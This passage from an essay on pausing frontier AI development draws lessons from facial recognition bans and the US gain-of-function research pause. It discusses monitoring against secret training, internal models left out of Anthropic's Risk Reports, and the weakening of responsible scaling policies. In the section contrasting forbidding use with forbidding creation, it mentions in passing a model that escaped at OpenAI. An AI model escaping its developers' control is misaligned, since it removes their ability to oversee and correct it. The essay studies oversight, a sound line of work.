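Growing stocks of chips could also limit how long a pause can last. In Gan's model, two countries can sustain an agreement as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating. As computing power grows, a secret project reaches the frozen frontier sooner, which leaves the other country less time to respond. In one worked example, the agreement is sustainable for 18.9 months. That number depends on Gan's assumptions, but the mechanism is a reason to limit both training and the growth of computing power during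 a pause.

### Models that stay inside the company

New Orleans police omitted arrests based on live facial recognition alerts from their reports to the city council. An AI company can similarly use a model that the public has never seen. A law that covered only model releases would miss this internal use, including using one model to build the next.

Anthropic now promises a Risk Report every three to six months. According to Williams and Freund, the reports cover every public model, but they cover an internal model only if Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. If the company wrongly decides that an internal model poses no such risks, the report omits it. New Orleans had a similar gap, because the council relied on the police to recognize that live alerts belonged in their reports.

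A law could require a report on every model trained with more than a set amount of computing power, which would be a better trigger than one that depends on the company's opinion. Someone other than the company could also keep a second set of records, as the state agencies that handle face searches in Massachusetts can. Companies that rent out data centres could record large training runs, though this wouldn't help with developers that own their data centres.

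AI companies may find it harder to keep secrets than detectives do, because many people work on a frontier model, while a single officer can get an illegal face search done by email. Anthropic shares unredacted Risk Reports with staff who have regular clearance and has an anonymous channel for reporting violations of its policy. These arrangements help only if employees recognize a problem and someone outside the company can act on what they report.

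### Companies that write and check their own rules

Detroit's first facial recognition policy was detailed, and police still arrested Porcha Woodruff under it. The city later adopted stricter rules that a federal court can enforce. Most AI safety frameworks are closer to the first policy, because the company writes the rules, judges whether it has followed them and can change them.

METR, a research group that evaluates AI models, originally defined these frameworks in *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023). In such a policy, a developer states what level of AI capability it can handle safely with its current protections, and when it would be too dangerous to continue without better ones. METR expected from the start that voluntary commitments would not be enough.

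Anthropic weakened its commitment to pause in stages. Under the first version, in 2023, it might loosen its restrictions only in an "extreme emergency", such as when a reckless developer was about to cause a global catastrophe. The second version let it lower its safeguards if a competitor was about to reach a dangerous capability without equivalent protections. The third version, in February 2026, dropped the pause commitment. Anthropic had issued three more revisions by May 26, for a total of four versions in 91 days. Frequent revision can be sensible when the models change so quickly, but it makes any one promise less reliable than a commitment that is harder to weaken, such as the Detroit police's settlement.

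The old policy also gave Anthropic an incentive not to declare that a model had crossed a threshold, because a declaration could trigger expensive protections or a pause. The company gave this as one of its reasons for changing the policy. Police departments that count their own violations have a similar incentive not to find any.

Williams and Freund first reacted badly to the new policy, then came to think that admitting the constraints was better than leaving in place a promise the company would not honour. They still found that the new reports relied largely on self-reporting. An independent reviewer has to examine a report only if it covers a "highly capable" model and Anthropic considers the report significantly redacted. They also argued that a company that can't pause alone because of competition should push harder for regulation. Amodei's November plan, which includes mandatory outside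 tests, partly does this.

The Detroit case is an argument for outside enforcement, and a pause on frontier research would need that as much as any set of rules. If a company could decide for itself whether a training run counted as frontier research, it could continue its work during the pause.

### Do safety rules excuse the race?

Selinger and Hartzog fear that procedures make surveillance look legitimate. Some people in the AI debate say the same about responsible scaling policies.

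Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher, defended responsible scaling policies in *RSPs are pauses done right* (2023). Hubinger argued that anyone who wants a pause presumably has a condition in mind for ending it and should write that condition into the policy. A company would stop scaling up its models when one reached a dangerous capability and resume when it could meet a safety target. Governments would then make the policies compulsory. Hubinger argued that companies would accept this more readily than an immediate halt because it restricts future models rather than present ones.

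Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, wrote in *Thoughts on responsible scaling policies and regulation* that a government rule requiring better protections before a company trains a larger model would amount to a temporary pause if those protections took a long time to develop.

Critics replying to *RSPs are pauses done right* worried that responsible scaling policies "legitimise" the assumption that scaling is safe until a test shows otherwise. One called Anthropic's policy an excuse to keep scaling "while being respectably cautious". Another pointed out that tests can catch only dangers somebody has thought of.

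Events since 2023 have partly supported both sides. The companies' frameworks became a foundation for laws in California, New York and the EU, much as Hubinger had hoped. But in the state laws and in Anthropic's own policy, the duties to publish and report survived better than the duty to stop. That looks like the symbolic compliance Edelman described, though it doesn't show that legislators would have ordered a halt if the frameworks had never existed. Anthropic's reversal supports a distinction drawn in a later comment on Hubinger's essay, which suggested that policies required by international regulation could be pauses done right, but voluntary ones are not.

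A sharper version of the dispute began in autumn 2026, when the blogger Scott Alexander criticized SURA ("stop unilaterally, raise awareness"), a strategy in which people worried about AI quit the companies building it and warn the public. As a last resort, Alexander would have the most safety-minded companies race ahead, then use their lead to make their models safer before rivals caught up. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, replied that this is in practice the same as a nationalist race to build AI first, since both plans call for companies that consider themselves the good guys to accelerate.

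The two sides agree on more than this exchange suggests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Scott Alexander's Against SURA Seems Deeply Confused*, argues that anyone helping to build something that might kill everyone needs a very good reason not to stop, but notes that Alexander supports a global pause too. Pace (2026), in *Better Analogies to Joining the AI Race*, quotes Alexander ranking a mutual pause that includes governments first and a pause among the most safety-minded companies second.

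Irving (2026), in *Against strawmanning unilateral pauses*, proposes a middle course in which one company stops frontier training, moves its researchers to safety work and products, and resumes training if its rivals don't follow. This limits how much of its lead the company could lose. The main difficulty would be judging, from ambiguous evidence, whether its rivals were following.

In June 2020, IBM stopped selling facial recognition to police, and Amazon and Microsoft followed. But Clearview AI kept selling it, and one holdout could matter much more in frontier AI.

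### How a pause would end

None of the eight facial recognition moratoria ended because tests showed the software was ready. International agreements also offer little guidance on when to end a moratorium. Finke surveyed treaties on nuclear arms, biological weapons, warships and the environment, and found none that set specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. Their exit terms mostly cover what happens when one country wants to leave.

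A fixed end date for a pause is easy to verify, but developers who expect the pause to lapse can use the time to prepare for faster development. Governments could instead ask a council of experts whether development had become safe. The council could estimate the chance of catastrophe, but governments might weigh the risks differently and resent being bound by its answer. Its decision would be easier to check if it judged only whether researchers had solved a list of technical problems, but the list might omit the most important one.

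Finke recommends restrictions for a fixed period while a new organization works out conditions for safe development. This resembles New York's law on facial recognition in schools, and Finke's agreement would need a clause like the one in that law to keep the restrictions in force if the organization didn't finish in time. Countries could withdraw from the agreement in extraordinary circumstances with four months' notice, which is about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken.

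Hubinger's approach assumes that a company will eventually meet the conditions for resuming. A reply to the essay argued that nobody should presume a pause is temporary, because scientists may not find a way to make the next generation of AI safe. On that view, the developer must prove to outsiders that it is safe, however long that takes.

Carlsmith distinguishes "red-lighting", which means stopping all further progress, from "green-lighting", which means approving further steps once they are safe enough. Green-lighting is especially hard between rival countries, because inspectors may need to see algorithms that each country wants to keep secret. It may also concentrate power in whoever gives the approval. A complete halt avoids some of these problems for a while, but if it can't last, countries will soon have to decide what to approve.

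People also have opposite fears about what would follow a pause. Carlsmith mentions an "overhang", in which progress builds up during the pause and then reaches a society that hasn't adapted to it. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, instead expects investors to leave, causing an AI winter from which the field would struggle to recover. wolajacy thinks never building superintelligence would be worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks an extremely long stop is unlikely, because people are unlikely to forget about something so valuable.

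What happens when a pause ends probably depends on what it left unrestricted. If companies kept buying chips and improving algorithms, AI capabilities would jump when the pause ended, though governments could soften the jump by raising the limit on computing power in steps. If the money went elsewhere, progress would restart slowly. The facial recognition record doesn't show which is more likely, because no city ban was large enough to stop companies from investing in the software or improving it.

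### Forbidding use and forbidding creation

Most city bans restrict the use of a finished product, which other customers keep paying to improve. A worldwide pause on frontier AI development would stop developers from building better systems. If the pause were a mistake, everyone could lose years of medical and scientific advances, which is much more than one city loses by giving up face searches.

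Wrongly permitting a frontier AI deployment could also do much more harm than wrongly permitting police facial recognition. Police rules on facial recognition improved because wrongful arrests exposed their flaws and the people arrested could sue. AI companies can also learn from small failures, as OpenAI did after a model escaped. But regulators' long record of learning from wrongful arrests is no evidence against MIRI's fear of an AI failure that nobody could correct.

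Supporters of a pause can point out that bans seemed to work best where police had barely started using facial recognition, and that nobody has built superintelligence yet. If AI companies come to depend on models that build other models, a halt will be harder to impose, as Britain may find if it tries to stop police using live facial recognition.

Supporters of regulation can reply that Detroit cut its searches by about 90 percent without a ban, and that Congress has failed to pass a facial recognition moratorium since 2020, even though far less money was at stake than in frontier AI. Public concern may not be enough to change that. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an October 2026 AP-NORC poll in which 64 percent of American adults said AI was developing too fast. A global pause would also need the agreement of China, whose government doesn't answer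 to American voters. Mandatory inspections could begin without China and would give governments some of the tools they'd need to enforce a later pause.

### The pause on gain-of-function research

The United States has paused gain-of-function research, replaced the pause with rules and then replaced the rules with a ban. This research gives an organism new or stronger properties, and the most controversial experiments make viruses deadlier or easier to spread. It is closer to frontier AI than facial recognition is in two respects. The research itself creates the hazard, and an accident could harm people all over the world. Undark's *The Long, Contentious Battle to Regulate Gain-of-Function Work* (2024) cites an estimate by virologist Michael Imperiale that perhaps a dozen laboratories do the most worrying work.

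Scientists first halted some bird flu experiments voluntarily. In late 2011, government advisers reviewed two papers on making H5N1 spread through the air between ferrets, which researchers use as a model for people. In January 2012, the scientists involved and their colleagues agreed to stop such experiments for 60 days. They extended the halt to about a year and then ended it themselves, according to Epstein (2025), in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. OpenAI likewise decided for itself when to resume.

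The government imposed its own pause in October 2014, after safety lapses at federal laboratories. It stopped funding experiments that might make influenza, MERS or SARS viruses more harmful or more transmissible in mammals until it adopted a new policy. The pause initially affected 18 projects, seven of which later received exemptions.

Adopting the policy took more than three years and involved two international symposia, a contractor's study of risks and benefits, and a report from an advisory board. The Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) lifted its pause in December 2017, when it introduced a review process. Other agencies didn't create one, so the pause stayed in force for them. Like New York's law on schools, the pause didn't expire while officials were still deciding. But it ended when a policy existed, not when somebody had shown that the experiments were safe, so it's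 a poor precedent for an AI pause that lasts until there is a scientific consensus, as some people want.

No rush followed, and HHS reviewed only four projects in about seven years. According to ASPR's *Research Reviews*, the official record, HHS approved two with changes and refused to fund the enhanced-pathogen work in the other two. The approved projects got their funds back only in 2019. This is weak evidence about AI, though, because the government controlled the money and no investors were trying to make up for lost time.

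Reviewers may have seen only a small share of the relevant research. In a survey that Epstein cites, 63 of 361 respondents said their institutions did work that might create an enhanced potential pandemic pathogen. Some respondents may have worked at the same institution or misunderstood the term, and their answers are hard to reconcile with Imperiale's figure of a dozen laboratories. If the respondents were right, most of this research went unreviewed. The agency funding a project decided whether to refer it for review, much as Anthropic decides which internal models belong in its reports. The National Institutes of Health (NIH), for example, decided that the coronavirus research it funded in Wuhan didn't need the extra review.

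NIH's *USG Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) records that federal agencies began suspending gain-of-function research again in 2025, even though rules already governed it. In July 2026 the *United States Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) prohibited federal funding for "dangerous" gain-of-function work, which NIH's *Release of the U.S. Government Policy for Stopping High-Risk Life Sciences Research* (2026) called the first explicit prohibition. The argument over whether Covid-19 came from a laboratory probably contributed more to the ban than dissatisfaction with the review process did. A government can evidently tighten rules into a ban, but it may do so only after a disaster or a suspected one.

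The new policy also tries to fix the referral problem. An independent body will review borderline proposals and may audit up to a quarter of scientists' declarations that their work isn't potentially dangerous gain-of-function research. Scientists still make the first declaration. SEJ's *New U.S. Rules On Risky Pathogen Research Draw Mixed Reviews* (2026) reports that even some supporters of tighter regulation fear the policy's vague wording will cause confusion.

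The US government paused the virus research by withholding grants, but stopping all privately funded experiments would take a new law. That gap would be much larger in AI, where private companies pay for most frontier training. To pause that training, the government would have to forbid companies from spending their own money on it.
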